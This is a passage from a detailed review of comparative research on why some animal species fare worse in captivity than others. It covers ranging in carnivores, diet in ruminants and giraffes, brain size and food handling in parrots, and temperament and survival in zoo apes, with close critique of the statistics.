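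Bandeli and colleagues suggest that an itinerant animal might lack control, novelty or mental challenge in a zoo. A carnivore that paces along a fence may be trying to relocate, in which case it might benefit from more control, such as linked enclosures, several dens, or a shower or heater it can turn on. Keepers could provide novelty by moving animals between enclosures or introducing unfamiliar objects. Puzzles, training and even mazes might help if the animal lacks mental challenge because it no longer has to remember where food was and work out when it will be worth going back.

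The comparison can't show which of the three explanations is right, because an animal that often relocates in the wild makes more choices, meets more new things and has more to remember. The size of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, might have given a clue about mental challenge. But it showed no link with range size in a small sample, so the team dropped it before testing whether it was related to pacing.

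Experiments could separate the explanations. A zoo could let some animals move freely between two familiar enclosures, which gives them control but little novelty. It could move others to new enclosures on the keepers' schedule, which gives them novelty without control. A third group could stay in its usual enclosure and get puzzles to solve. Some zoos already use these methods, but nobody had compared them when Bandeli's team wrote in 2023.

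The team also concluded that extra space alone, running wheels or chances to hunt would not solve the underlying problem. This goes further than its evidence, because the team measured how much space species use in the wild and didn't test what happens when a zoo gives an animal more. A larger enclosure may help because it has more places to choose from, and Miller and colleagues found fewer infant deaths in larger ones. Making feeding more interesting reduces pacing by about half on average, a substantial benefit even if pacing has little to do with hunting. Hiding food also gives the animal some novelty and a problem to solve.

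The Royal Society's press release, published on Scimex as *Polar bear's nomadic lifestyle makes zoo life a bore*, states that itinerant lifestyles "are the reason" polar bears are hard to keep well. The paper is more cautious about the cause, and says the results can't definitively pinpoint what frustrates these animals.

### Weak points in the evidence

The key model has 19 species, one fewer than the recommended minimum, and the model that ruled out predation risk has only 13. The team could still detect a strong link in such a small sample, as it did between the ratio and pacing. Its rejection of other traits is less certain because it could have missed weak effects.

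Bandeli's team used one-tailed tests wherever it had predicted the direction of a link. A one-tailed test counts only results in the predicted direction, which halves the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least this strong by chance. This hardly matters for pacing, where the p-value for the ratio was below 0.0001. But for deaths of young animals, the p-value without polar bears was 0.05, and a two-tailed test would have roughly doubled it to 0.10, which most researchers would not call significant.

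The zoo studies are uneven too. Cats dominate the data, and some species have barely enough animals to be included. The pacing observations date from 1950 to 2016 and the deaths from 2010 to 2019, so the two outcomes partly come from different eras of zookeeping. Many studies also left out basic facts about housing, and Kroshko's team could find typical enclosure sizes for only 17 of its 51 species.

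Even the pacing figure for polar bears, the most influential species, is unsettled. Polar bears that paced did so in about 30% of observations in the 2016 study and 52% in the 2023 study, which added five more years of research. A change of that size in other species could alter the slope of the line, though the ratio predicted pacing with or without polar bears.

The ratio is also only an indirect measure of an itinerant life. Bandeli and colleagues would have preferred data on how many dens each animal uses in a year, but these exist for few species. A wolf that patrols its whole range every fortnight could have the same ratio as an animal that settles in one corner for months before moving on. Tracking collars could distinguish the two. In *Wild canids and felids differ in their reliance on reused travel routeways*, Fagan and colleagues (2025) analysed satellite tracks of 1,239 wild carnivores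 from 34 species and found that members of the dog family had about 15% more regularly used routes, for the size of their ranges, than cats did. Similar tracks could show how long each species stays in one area and how often it returns.

The best test of the ratio would be whether it predicts how new species fare. Based on the two species' ratios, Bandeli and colleagues expect coyotes to do well in captivity and wolves to pace more and lose more young. But Kroshko and colleagues had named coyotes as vulnerable because they chase prey over long distances. Neither team had enough data on coyotes to settle the matter. In the older infant records, the typical zoo lost 44% of its coyote pups within 30 days and 20% of its wolf pups, the opposite of what the ratio predicts. However, the coyote figure comes from only 30 births, compared with 2,061 for wolves.

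Mason told Cosby that the ratio helps explain why giant pandas do badly in captivity despite their small ranges, since they keep moving to wherever the bamboo is best. Pandas do breed poorly in zoos, but in Kroshko's data the pandas that paced did so in only about 5% of observations, much less than polar bears. That figure comes from three animals, so it is weak evidence about pandas in general.

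### Primates, hoofed mammals and parrots

Roaming may matter for primates as well as carnivores. Pomerantz, Meiri and Terkel (2013) watched 214 primates of 24 species in six Israeli zoos and found that they tended to pace more if their species made long daily journeys in the wild. Because the researchers observed the animals themselves, they could measure every species in the same way and include animals that didn't pace. But six zoos in one country may not be typical.

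Kroshko and colleagues note that in primates, daily distance mattered irrespective of range size. This supports the general idea that roaming animals find captivity harder, but it fits poorly with the explanation for carnivores, which pace less when their daily distance is high relative to their range size. Primates may have a need to travel that carnivores lack, or daily distance may be a proxy for something else, such as the variety of food a species looks for.

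The primates' other common problem, pulling out their own hair, had a different predictor. According to Mellor's 2018 guide, it was worse in species that live in large groups in the wild, and worst where zoo groups were smallest compared with wild ones. So a trait can predict one kind of stereotypic behaviour but not another, even in the same animals.

Mellor and Mason list wide ranging as a risk factor for carnivores and primates but not for hoofed mammals or parrots. Hoofed mammals seldom pace, and their stereotypic behaviour mostly involves the mouth, such as bar chewing or tongue rolling. Knowing how species move around in the wild would give a zoo some help in choosing between a red fox and a polar bear, but little in choosing between two antelopes or two parrots.

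## Testing feeding habits and brain size as explanations

How far an antelope or parrot species roams in the wild doesn't predict how well it fares in captivity, so researchers have tested other traits. They have focused on feeding habits in hoofed mammals, and on both feeding habits and brain size in parrots.

Much of the evidence on food comes from ruminants, hoofed mammals that ferment their food in a multi-chambered stomach and chew it again. Oryx and wildebeest are grazers, while moose and giraffes are browsers, which eat mostly leaves and twigs. Hay is easy to buy and store, but leafy branches are seasonal and bulky. Martin, Clavadetscher and Clauss (2025) explain in *Survey of husbandry and feeding management and potential influencing factors* that zoos therefore used to feed giraffes mainly on grass hay and concentrates (energy-rich feeds such as cereals).

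### Browsers and grazers

*Mating system, feeding type and ex situ conservation effort determine life expectancy* (2011) compares ruminant species by dividing each one's average life expectancy in captivity by its maximum lifespan. Comparing age at death alone would mostly show which species are naturally long-lived. If a species lives 10 years on average and its maximum lifespan is 20, its relative life expectancy is 50%. The study uses records of 166,901 animals from 78 species in 850 facilities.

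Females had a higher relative life expectancy in species that eat more grass in the wild. Mellor and Mason give some examples from either end of the range:

| Species | Natural food | Average female lifespan in zoos, as a share of the species' maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Moose | Browse | 27% |
| Giraffe | Browse | 36% |
| Black wildebeest | Grass | 52% |
| Arabian oryx | Grass | 59% |

A weakness of this measure is that the maximum depends on very few animals. If one individual in the invented species lived to 25 instead of 20, relative life expectancy would fall from 50% to 40%, even though the others lived just as long as before. Such outliers add noise, but they would create a false link with diet only if browsers tended to have more extreme records than grazers.

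A species might also have a low figure because many of its animals die young wherever they live. Müller, Hatt and colleagues (2010) therefore compared captive and wild deer of three species. Reindeer and red deer lived at least as long in captivity as in the wild, but roe deer had shorter lives in captivity. Roe deer depend most on browse, so the result fits the larger study, although three species are too few to establish a rule. Mellor and Mason also cite research showing that ruminants' death rates rise more slowly with age in zoos than in the wild, and that browsers benefit much less from this than grazers.

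The 2011 study found that relative life expectancy was higher in species with an international studbook, a register of the captive population that zoos use to plan breeding. Better planning may have helped these species, or zoos may take more care of animals they consider important enough for a studbook.

Among males, monogamous species did better than polygamous ones. The researchers pointed out that males of polygamous species also tend to die young relative to females in the wild, and concluded that the disadvantage comes from the males' own biology. In *Does sexual selection shape sex differences in longevity and senescence patterns*, Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues found support for this in captive ruminants, since males began to age earlier in species where one male mates with several females. If that is right, these males would live shorter lives than the females even with perfect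 care in a zoo.

### Stereotypic behaviour in hoofed mammals

Browsers might die early in zoos simply because the food damages their health. But Lewis, Parker and colleagues (2022) studied 38 hoofed species, from farmed pigs to zoo giraffes, in *Risk factors for stereotypic behaviour in captive ungulates*, and found that browsers are also more prone to stereotypic behaviour.

Most comparative studies use a single number for each species, which hides differences between good and bad zoos. Lewis's team put species' natural traits and individual animals' conditions into one statistical model. The team could then estimate the effect of being a browser while allowing for how keepers fed the animals, and the effect of feeding while allowing for species.

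| Trait or condition | Stereotypic behaviour |
|---|---|
| Browses rather than grazes in the wild | More common |
| Gets concentrates | More common |
| Gets separate meals rather than constant access to food | More common |
| Mates promiscuously in the wild | More common |
| Ranges widely or is very active in the wild | No clear difference |
| Lives with companions in captivity | No clear difference |

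The results for browsing and for feeding support each other. A hidden difference between browsers and grazers, such as temperament, could explain why browsers are worse affected, but it would not easily explain the link with concentrates and separate meals.

The mating result is harder to interpret. Lewis and colleagues suggested that promiscuous animals suffer when keepers deny them mates. But the sample contained no monogamous species, and the data were too incomplete to check whether promiscuous species differed from the rest in diet. Mellor and Mason point out that an animal might miss frequent mating, a variety of partners or the chance to choose a partner. If lack of choice is the problem, species that are choosy in the wild should be worst affected in zoos where staff assign partners.

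Mellor and Mason also tested whether hoofed mammals prone to stereotypic behaviour die earlier. Relative life expectancy was on average 7 percentage points lower in the 7 species with reported stereotypic behaviour than in the 14 without (confidence interval 1 to 13). They call this result provisional, with good reason. Some species were represented by fewer than five animals, and a species may have no reports of stereotypic behaviour because nobody has watched it for long. The result was also sensitive to single species. The link became much stronger when just one of the white rhino, the black rhino or the sitatunga (a marsh antelope) was removed.

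Bad digestion might cause both odd mouth movements and early death. Mellor and Mason looked for evidence in post-mortem reports on 30 ruminant species from a South African zoo. Browsers seemed more prone to diet-related damage to the rumen (the largest stomach chamber), abnormal tooth wear and poor body condition. However, each pattern depended on leaving out a different species, so chance could have produced them.

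### How zoos improved the lives of giraffes

Keepers have long considered giraffes difficult to keep, partly because giraffes are browsers. *Assessing zoo giraffe survivorship* (2024) analysed zoo records from around the world and found that giraffes of all ages now survive better than they used to. Calf survival improved steadily, while most of the improvement in adults came among animals born since 2000, a period when zoos published several sets of guidelines on giraffe care. Giraffes now generally survive better in zoos than in the wild.

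This is consistent with the figure of 36% for female giraffes, which comes from older records and compares the average giraffe with the longest-lived one. The newer study instead compares zoo giraffes with wild ones, many of which die young.

Giraffes can't have evolved much in a few decades, so the improvement over time must come mainly from how people keep them. Changes in feeding are probably part of the reason. In 2013, 41% of the European zoos in one survey gave their giraffes high-fibre pellets, which are less likely than starchy feed to make the rumen too acidic. The share was 80% in 2016, and 98% in a 2019 survey by Martin's team that included North America. Fewer zoos now feed giraffes grass, whose abrasive particles may have been wearing down their teeth.

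But other things changed besides diet. Giraffes lose heat easily, and the European guidelines of 2006 recommend keeping barns at about 20°C. Martin and colleagues cite a report linking more than half of the giraffe deaths in US and Canadian zoos over two years to cold conditions. Better heating could therefore explain some of the gain, and the survival records can't separate its effect from that of better food.

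Martin's team looked for a link between diet and health in 211 giraffes, using photographs to score how well covered their hips were. Giraffes that got more high-fibre pellets tended to be in better condition, and those that got more cereals and other starchy feed tended to be in worse condition. The correlations were weak in summer, at 0.23 for pellets and −0.16 for starchy feed (0 means no link, and 1 or −1 a perfect one). The link with starchy feed was much stronger in the 17 oldest giraffes (−0.70 in winter). But keepers may have been giving rich food to animals that were already thin, and the team tested many combinations without correcting for the number of tests. Enclosure size and group size showed no clear link with condition.

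The repair is also incomplete. In summer, 93% of the zoos offered browse, but only 4% let giraffes eat as much of it as they wanted, and some gave each animal a small branch a day. About half of the zoos still used starchy feed. Zoo giraffes also spend less time feeding than wild giraffes, and *ZooMonitor Community*, a paper about a shared system for recording zoo animals' behaviour, cites several studies suggesting that this may be connected with their repetitive licking and tongue movements. Martin and colleagues recommend slow feeders, which make a giraffe extract all of its pellets with its tongue.

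Giraffes now have fewer calves in zoos because the zoos chose to breed fewer. In 2014 the coordinator of the European breeding programme advised them to limit new calves, and since then the zoo population has been ageing instead of growing.

### Food handling and brain size in parrots

Researchers can test several explanations at once in parrots, because species differ widely in diet, social life and brain size, while many live in similar homes. Mellor and colleagues used two sets of data. An online survey, open to owners for 15 months, covered the behaviour of 1,378 pet birds from 50 species. A 1991 census of private breeding centres in the United States provided hatching rates for 115 species. The team adjusted these rates for how many eggs each species lays in the wild. The pets and the breeding birds were different animals, recorded decades apart.

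The team divided the pets' stereotypic behaviour into whole-body behaviour, such as route-tracing or twirling the head; feather damage; and other oral behaviour, such as repeatedly biting the cage bars. Whole-body behaviour occurred in 23.2% of the birds and feather damage in 20.8%.

The table shows how much of the variation between species each trait explained, after allowing for the other factors in the model. Only the figures in bold were statistically significant.

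| Trait | Feather damage | Other oral behaviour | Whole-body behaviour | Hatching rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild food needs long handling | **16%** | 6% | 1% | 1% |
| Wild food needs long searching | 1% | under 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Large brain for body size | 2% | **26%** | **19%** | under 1% |
| Many reported feeding innovations | 2% | under 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Varied diet in the wild | under 1% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
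| Threatened with extinction | 1% | 1% | under 1% | 3% |
| Number of captive pairs | not tested | not tested | not tested | **8%** |

Parrots that naturally eat foods they must crack, peel or pull apart, such as nuts, tree seeds and insects, were more likely to damage their feathers. Parrots with large brains were more likely to bite the bars or pace, but no more likely to damage their feathers. Both results held when the team repeated the analysis leaving out one species at a time.

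The researchers ran 27 tests on the three kinds of stereotypic behaviour, and chance alone would make one or two of these significant. The link between brain size and oral behaviour is hard to dismiss, because with about 50 species, chance would produce a link that strong in fewer than one test in 1,000. The result for food handling is less secure. Chance would produce a link that strong in roughly one test in 200, so the probability of getting at least one in 27 independent tests is about one in eight. But researchers had suspected for years that a lack of foraging causes plucking, which makes the result more credible than if the team had stumbled on it while searching through the data.

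Nobody had timed enough wild parrots eating, so the team inferred the amount of handling from the type of food, which is a crude measure. Owners of troubled birds may also have been more eager to fill in the survey. That would make the behaviour seem more common than it is, but it would distort the comparison between species only if it happened more in some species than in others.

Neither food handling nor brain size predicted hatching. The only reliable predictor was how few captive pairs a species had. Threatened species also seemed to breed worse once the team allowed for the size of their feeding flocks, but this result depended on just two species. Rarity in captivity may therefore matter more than rarity in the wild.

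### From a large brain to boredom

Mellor and colleagues describe their result as the first empirical evidence that intelligence can make captivity worse. They measured skull volume and repetitive behaviour, and explaining the link between the two by saying that intelligent birds get bored requires several assumptions.

Relative brain size is a reasonable but indirect measure of intelligence. Birds with large brains for their weight tend to have a larger pallium, the region that handles general cognition, and they behave more flexibly in the wild. Blue-and-yellow macaws, which are prone to these kinds of stereotypic behaviour, have more forebrain neurons than rhesus monkeys. The study also used a more direct measure of intelligence, the number of reports of a species feeding in a new way, but it predicted nothing. That measure may be too patchy, because birdwatchers can't report what a parrot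 does high in a remote forest, and the team could correct for this only by counting the scientific papers published on each species.

Large-brained parrots might also differ from others in some way that has little to do with intelligence. For example, they might live longer and so have more years to develop a habit. The team checked several features of the pet population and adjusted for the share of birds in standard cages, which was related to brain size. Such adjustments can't rule out the effects of unmeasured traits.

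Small-brained parrots may also be just as distressed as large-brained ones but sit still, as some mice do, and an owner would probably not report a quiet bird as a problem. The lack of a link between brain size and hatching would fit this explanation. Mellor and colleagues think it more likely that small-brained species do cope better and that the breeding records were too noisy to show it. They note that the parrots that breed most readily in captivity tend not to become invasive when released, which suggests they have smaller brains, and that birds' brains shrink relative to their bodies under domestication. Both observations are suggestive, but neither measures how a pet parrot feels. Recording both inactivity and pacing in the same birds would be a better test.

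If intelligent parrots do suffer more, the reason could be boredom, frustration or disrupted brain development. A bored animal lacks stimulation, so it should take an interest in almost anything new. A frustrated animal wants something in particular, such as to get out, so a new toy shouldn't satisfy it for long. If a monotonous cage disrupts the development of a large brain, conditions early in life should matter most, and a stimulating home might do little for an adult. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because all three would make large-brained species more stereotypic.

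The result also does not extend to captive animals in general. Kroshko and colleagues found that brain volume did not predict pacing in carnivores. Mellor and Mason list brain size as untested in primates and hoofed mammals, and Mellor and colleagues wanted whales and dolphins studied too. The common argument that apes, elephants and dolphins are too clever for captivity may be right, but so far it is based on what these animals can do, not on comparisons between cleverer and less clever species.

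Being a generalist seems to matter less than having a large brain. In parrots, neither the variety of a species' diet nor the variety of its habitats predicted any of the problems. Some zoo writers had expected species with varied diets to get bored in captivity, while others had expected them to settle in most easily.

### Telling a missing nutrient from a missing activity

A parrot that plucks itself when fed on pellets may lack something in the food, something to do with its beak or something to think about. These needs are easy to confuse, since a wild diet supplies all of them together. They nevertheless lead to different predictions:

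| What the animal lacks | Which species should do worst | What should help | What should not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nutrient or type of fibre | Those whose wild food differs most in content from captive food | The missing substance, even ground up in a dish | A feeder that makes the usual food harder to reach |
| An activity, such as cracking or stripping food | Those that handle their food longest in the wild | The usual food in a form that takes the same movements | The missing substance in a form the animal can swallow at once |
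| Mental occupation | Those with the greatest ability to learn and solve problems | New problems, even without food | A familiar task repeated every day |

A keeper could test these predictions with walnuts. One group of parrots would get shelled nuts, with ground shell added in case the fibre matters, and another would get the same number of nuts in their shells. The two diets have nearly the same content, so if only the second group plucked less, the birds must have needed the work of cracking the shells. A third group could get shelled nuts inside a different puzzle each day, preferably one that a bird solves by sliding or pulling something rather than cracking it. If the puzzles reduced pacing and bar-biting but not plucking, that would suggest that plucking and pacing have separate causes, as the comparison of species implies.

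The existing evidence suggests that activity is a more likely explanation for plucking than nutrients, but doesn't rule nutrients out. Mellor and colleagues cite experiments in which hens pecked at feathers with the same fixed movements they use in feeding. Making food harder to get is also one of the more effective treatments for plucking in parrots. But hens may eat feathers to make up for a lack of fibre. Nuts and insects contain cellulose and chitin, tough materials that processed food may lack, so parrots that swallow their feathers could be doing the same.

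Mellor and Mason suggest another possible explanation for both parrots and browsers. Where food grows in scattered patches, finding some suggests more may be near, so eating may trigger an urge to search close by. In captivity, the animal would empty its dish and then search for food that isn't there. This could explain why separate meals are worse for hoofed mammals than constant access to food, since every meal would set off another search. The explanation fits parrots less well, because species that depend on scattered or hidden food were no more likely to damage their feathers than other parrots.

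A reliable food supply can also harm captive animals. Mellor (2020), in *Does natural foraging niche influence captive animal health and welfare?*, compared lemur species and found that those adapted to unpredictable food in the wild might be more prone to gaining weight in captivity. An animal that evolved to eat whatever it can before the next shortage may keep doing so when the shortage never comes. Keepers would have to limit how much such a lemur eats, even of the right food.

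## Allowing for temperament and upbringing

As many as 40% of pet grey parrots damage their own feathers, but most do not, although they all have the same beak and large brain. A prediction about a species describes an average, so a keeper also has to judge the individual animal. Individuals differ in upbringing and in temperament, a lasting tendency to be fearful, bold, curious or aggressive. Zoologists first used temperament to explain why whole species fare differently, and much of what they proposed is still conjecture.

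### Fear of people

Hediger thought captivity was hardest on animals that kept trying to flee. A wild animal runs when an enemy comes within a certain distance, which Hediger called its flight distance. If its enclosure is too small for it to stay that far from its keeper, the animal will be alarmed every day until it becomes tame. *The Visitor Effect on Zoo Animals* (Sherwen and Hemsworth, 2019) recounts Hediger's list of what a human can be to an animal: an enemy, prey, a partner, a lifeless part of the surroundings or a member of its own species. An animal is likely to suffer from people's presence if it sees them as enemies, but may enjoy it if it sees them as partners.

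Several findings in Sherwen and Hemsworth's review fit this idea. Cows on dairy farms with low milk yields were more afraid of people. Clouded leopards had lower levels of stress hormones in their droppings when keepers spent more time with them and when fewer keepers shared the work. Laboratory chimpanzees groomed each other more and showed less abnormal behavior when a familiar caretaker gave them ten extra minutes of friendly attention a day. These studies suggest that fear of people does harm and that keepers can reduce it. But each compares animals of the same species, so they don't show that naturally wary species do worse than bold ones.

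### Specialists and opportunists

In 1964 Desmond Morris, then curator of mammals at London Zoo, divided captive animals into specialists and opportunists. Specialists, such as snakes, eagles and anteaters, have one main way of getting food, and they rest when they are not hungry. Opportunists, such as monkeys and raccoons, live by trying whatever they come across, so they keep exploring after they have eaten. Morris expected specialists to be hard to provide for but calm once they had what they needed, and opportunists to be easy to feed but to grow restless in a cage where nothing changed.

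The theory's claim about specialists is hard to refute, because when a specialist does badly, one can always say that the zoo has not yet found what it needs. For giraffes, that was partly true. The claim about opportunists is easier to test. In the parrot study, neither a varied diet nor a record of inventing new ways to feed predicted any problem, though large-brained species did pace and bite their bars more. The study therefore offers some support for the idea that animals with active minds suffer in dull cages, but none for the idea that generalist feeders do.

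### Traits that suit animals to domestication

People have bred some species in captivity for thousands of years, so the traits of those species might show what helps an animal live under human control. The animal behaviour researcher Edward Price listed traits that favour domestication, including life in large groups with a rank order, promiscuous mating, a varied diet and a short flight distance. The geographer Jared Diamond counted 148 species of large plant-eating or omnivorous land mammals that people might have domesticated, 14 of which they did. He argued that any one of several traits was enough to rule a species out, including an expensive diet, slow growth, reluctance to breed in captivity, a vicious temper, a tendency to panic and the lack of a rank order that a human could take over.

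Both lists are weak guides to thriving because they describe what makes an animal useful and manageable, and an animal can be both while faring badly. Promiscuous mating is on Price's list because it lets a farmer pair any male with any female, yet promiscuous hoofed mammals turned out to be more prone to stereotypic behaviour. Price and Diamond also based their lists on species whose fate they already knew, so those species can't be used to test the lists.

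Domestication also changed the animals. A modern cow is calm around people partly because farmers bred from calm cattle for many generations. Sherwen and Hemsworth point out that zoos have not deliberately bred animals to suit life with humans, though some unplanned selection has no doubt occurred. A zebra in a zoo therefore has to cope with captivity using roughly the temperament that zebras evolved while living among lions.

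### Weed species

Mason's 2010 review proposed that "weed species", which flourish in places that people have disturbed, should also do well in captivity. These animals are typically bold, flexible and non-migratory. *Plastic animals in cages* lists closeness to humans, an altered climate and limits on natural behaviour as conditions that cities and cages share. It warns that some species could be in "double jeopardy" because they struggle in both settings.

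Some of the support comes from invasive species. In 2006 Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer analysed all 2,362 freshwater fish, birds and mammals native to Europe or North America to see which had established themselves on the other continent. Of the 20 factors they tested, the best predictors of success were how many animals people had released and whether the species already lived with humans, as pets, farm animals or wild animals that live around people. We would expect this if the same traits helped animals to live beside people and to colonise new places. But Jeschke and Strayer looked at each species' history with humans and did not measure boldness. Pets and farm animals may also spread well because people look after them, or because people chose hardy species to keep.

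*Plastic animals in cages* tested whether a species' presence in captivity predicts its chances of settling when people move it to a new natural habitat. Presence in captivity is a rough measure of how well a species does there, since zoos keep pandas and polar bears because visitors like them. Breeding success would be a better measure, but the parrot species that breed most readily in captivity tend not to become invasive. House sparrows are also hard to fit, because they live alongside people but don't readily breed in captivity.

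The weed-species idea may fail because captivity differs from a city in one important way. *Plastic animals in cages* describes captivity as safer but more monotonous. A bold, exploratory fox in a town finds bins, sheds and gardens, while the same fox in a pen explores it in an afternoon and has nothing left to discover. By this reasoning, which is close to Morris's, the animals that cope best with change should suffer most where nothing changes. Mason's proposal and this one predict opposite results for the same species. The comparisons described so far settle only some of the points in dispute:

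| Trait of the species | Expected effect in captivity | Evidence from comparing species |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in one area | Better (Mason) | Supported in carnivores, but not in hoofed mammals or parrots |
| Varied diet | Better (Price, Mason) or worse (Morris) | No link in parrots |
| Invents new ways to feed | Better (Mason) or worse (Morris) | No link in parrots |
| Mates promiscuously | Better (Price) | Worse in hoofed mammals |
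| Lives in large groups | Better (Price, Diamond) | No link in parrots, and more hair-pulling in primates |
| Bold and calm near people | Better (Hediger, Price, Diamond, Mason) | Still conjecture |

Most of these writers agree on boldness, but it is the hardest trait to test because captivity alters it. According to *Captivity and habituation to humans raise curiosity in vervet monkeys*, captive hyenas are less afraid of new things than wild hyenas and explore more. One explanation is that they have energy and attention to spare because they don't have to look for food or watch for danger. Dull housing can have the opposite effect. In *Effects of Laboratory Housing on Exploratory Behaviour*, Cape mole-rats kept in a laboratory were less active than wild ones and reacted to unexpected events with aggression. If researchers found that the boldest zoo species were also the healthiest, good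 conditions might have produced both. To rule this out, they would need to measure boldness in wild members of each species, then see how captive members fared.

*Curious creatures* examined how several kinds of zoo animal respond to unfamiliar objects. It aimed to develop a measure of curiosity that works across species, so that researchers can later test whether curious animals cope better.

### Personality and survival in zoo apes

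Researchers have tested whether temperament predicts survival within a species, and the longest studies are of great apes. They asked keepers and others who knew each ape to score it on a questionnaire, then waited to see which apes died. For chimpanzees the questionnaire had 43 or 54 items, each with a short description of behaviour. "Fearful", for example, meant the animal overreacted to threats by screaming, grimacing or running away. Statistical analysis groups such items into a few broad dimensions. Extraverted apes are sociable, active and playful, agreeable ones are cooperative and seldom aggressive, and those high in neuroticism are easily upset. Openness means curiosity, and conscientiousness is roughly self-control.

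The psychologist Alexander Weiss took part in all three of the main studies:

| Apes | Number and follow-up | Linked with longer life | No clear link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorillas | 283, over 18 years | Extraversion | Dominance, neuroticism, agreeableness |
| Orangutans | 184, about 7 years | Rated happiness | Not applicable, as the study tested only happiness |
| Male chimpanzees | 216, 7 to 24 years | Agreeableness | Dominance, extraversion, conscientiousness, neuroticism, openness |
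| Female chimpanzees | 322, 7 to 24 years | None, after adjusting for age | All six dimensions |

The gorillas lived in 42 zoos. The Dian Fossey Gorilla Fund, which employed one of the researchers, announced the result in *Outgoing Gorillas Live Longer, Says New Study* (2012). The University of Edinburgh reports that the link between extraversion and longer life held regardless of the gorillas' age, sex and rearing, and of how often they had moved between zoos. This makes some rival explanations less likely, such as frequent moves making gorillas both withdrawn and short-lived.

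*Happy orang-utans live longer lives* (Weiss, Adams and King, 2011) compared orangutans whose well-being was rated one standard deviation above average, which is happier than about five in six, with those rated one standard deviation below. The difference in their risk of dying was about the same as that made by 11 years of age, so a happy 40-year-old had roughly the risk of an unhappy 29-year-old. The model adjusted for age, sex, species and moves between zoos. But only 31 orangutans died during the study, and six of those had no rating, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger than 11 years.

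The largest study, *Personality links with lifespan in chimpanzees* (Altschul, Hopkins and colleagues, 2018), followed 538 chimpanzees in zoos, research centres and sanctuaries in five countries, 187 of which died. It counted each animal only from the age at which keepers rated its personality, just as elephant studies count imported animals only from their arrival. Among males, each standard deviation of agreeableness was linked to a risk of dying at a given age that was about a third lower (hazard ratio 0.66, confidence interval 0.49 to 0.89). A male one standard deviation above average therefore had less than half the risk of a male one standard deviation below (0.66 × 0.66 ≈ 0.44). Adjusting the scores for how personality changes with age made the link slightly stronger.

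Females with high openness also seemed to live longer, with a hazard ratio of 0.77. But young chimpanzees are much more curious than old ones, and once the team adjusted for this, the confidence interval included 1, which would mean no effect. The team could not tell whether curiosity protects females or is just a sign of youth.

### Doubts about the chimpanzee result

The agreeableness result could be luck. Altschul's team tested six dimensions in each sex, and 12 tests would produce at least one link this strong by luck alone roughly one time in ten. The team did predict that agreeable chimpanzees would live longer, but not that this would apply only to males. The prediction is less impressive than it looks, because reviewers had complained that the first draft lacked clear hypotheses and explained its patterns after the fact.

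An earlier analysis, *Longevity and personality in captive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, used nearly 600 chimpanzees rated on the same questionnaires, so most were probably the same animals. In that analysis, extraversion had by far the strongest association with survival, in the opposite direction from agreeableness, and chimpanzees born in the wild lived significantly longer. In the 2018 analysis, neither extraversion nor birthplace was clearly linked to survival. Because a change of method can remove the strongest result in a dataset, the remaining results also deserve some caution.

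If the link is real, it has several possible explanations. Altschul and colleagues suggest that agreeable males follow a slower way of life, with fewer but steadier chances to mate, and that good relationships protect them. Agreeable males may simply start fewer fights and so get fewer wounds. Wild chimpanzees can split into smaller parties during conflicts, but a zoo group usually can't. Keepers may also find agreeable males easier to house with others and to examine when ill. In the wild, males who join forces to attack others are more likely to father young, so the temperament that prolongs a male's life in a zoo may not be the one natural selection favoured.

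Conscientious people tend to live longer, but the study found no such link in captive chimpanzees. The team's explanation is that conscientious people look after their health, whereas keepers decide what a captive chimpanzee eats and when it sees a vet, so self-control brings it little benefit. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect, but the explanation is plausible, and it implies that a trait can lose its value when someone else makes the decisions.

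The evidence from monkeys is no simpler. *Potential applications of personality assessments to the management of non-human primates* tabulates studies of temperament and health, many of which found no link. Among laboratory rhesus macaques, confident animals were more likely than others to develop chronic diarrhoea when staff relocated them, while nervous ones were less likely. In another study of the same species, both confident and anxious macaques had fewer injuries. Aggressive golden snub-nosed monkeys in zoos were ill less often and for shorter periods, which is not what the results for male chimpanzees would suggest. No single temperament seems to suit all captive primates, or even to protect one species from all the hazards it faces.

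### What keepers' ratings measure

A sick ape plays less, moves less and keeps to itself. Keepers who notice this may rate it low for extraversion and happiness even if nobody has diagnosed the illness. If the ape then dies of the illness, the low rating will seem to have predicted the death. Live Science's *Happiness a Key to Long Life for Humans and Orangutans* reports that Weiss still hoped to find out what connects happiness with long life. Undetected illness is a serious possibility for the orangutans, because the rated animals that died did so an average of only 3.4 years after their rating. Researchers can check by leaving out deaths in the first few years after the rating. If happiness ratings still predict survival, the link is more likely to reflect temperament.

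Low agreeableness is less obviously a symptom of illness, though pain can make an animal irritable. The gorilla and chimpanzee studies also had long follow-ups, and an illness already present when an animal was rated is unlikely to explain its death 15 years later.

There is some evidence that the ratings are reliable. Altschul and colleagues cite a case in which two different groups of people rated the same chimpanzees 35 years apart, using different questionnaires, and got similar results. Staff ratings also match behaviour that an outsider could count. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) with Positive Welfare Are Happier, Extraverted, and Emotionally Stable*, animals that staff rated as worse off were more likely to vomit and re-eat their food, eat faeces or drink urine, and they sat further from their companions.

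But raters are rarely independent. The reviewers of the chimpanzee paper pointed out that keepers talk to each other about their animals, so their agreement may partly reflect those conversations. Ratings of personality and happiness can also overlap. *Potential resilience treatments for orangutans (Pongo spp.)* cites a study in which personality accounted for about half of the variation in chimpanzees' well-being, and *Personality and subjective well-being in orangutans (Pongo pygmaeus and Pongo abelii)* reports that extraverted, agreeable and calm orangutans were happier. A rater who is fond of an ape may score it generously on everything, which would produce such links even if temperament had no effect on how the ape felt.

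A zoo vet has reason to look more closely at an animal with a low rating, whether the cause is temperament or illness. But anyone who wants to predict how well an animal will do in captivity, before it enters, needs to know which of the two the rating reflects.

### Captive-born and wild-caught animals

Birth in captivity seems to help some species and harm others. Captive-born bottlenose dolphins survived better than wild-caught ones, but Asian elephants born in zoos died earlier than those born in the wild. For chimpanzees, the 2018 study was inconclusive. Wild-born males' risk of death could have been anywhere from a third lower than that of other males to nearly three times as high. In a subset of animals with fuller records, the way people had reared them was not linked with lifespan.

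Comparisons between captive-born and wild-caught animals mix up at least three things. A captive-born animal may have parents that were suited to captivity, it grew up in captivity, and it was never captured. Jones, Munn and Byrne note in *Effects of captivity on house mice behaviour in a novel environment* that few studies have directly compared captive-reared and wild-caught animals, and that most of those can't separate the three.

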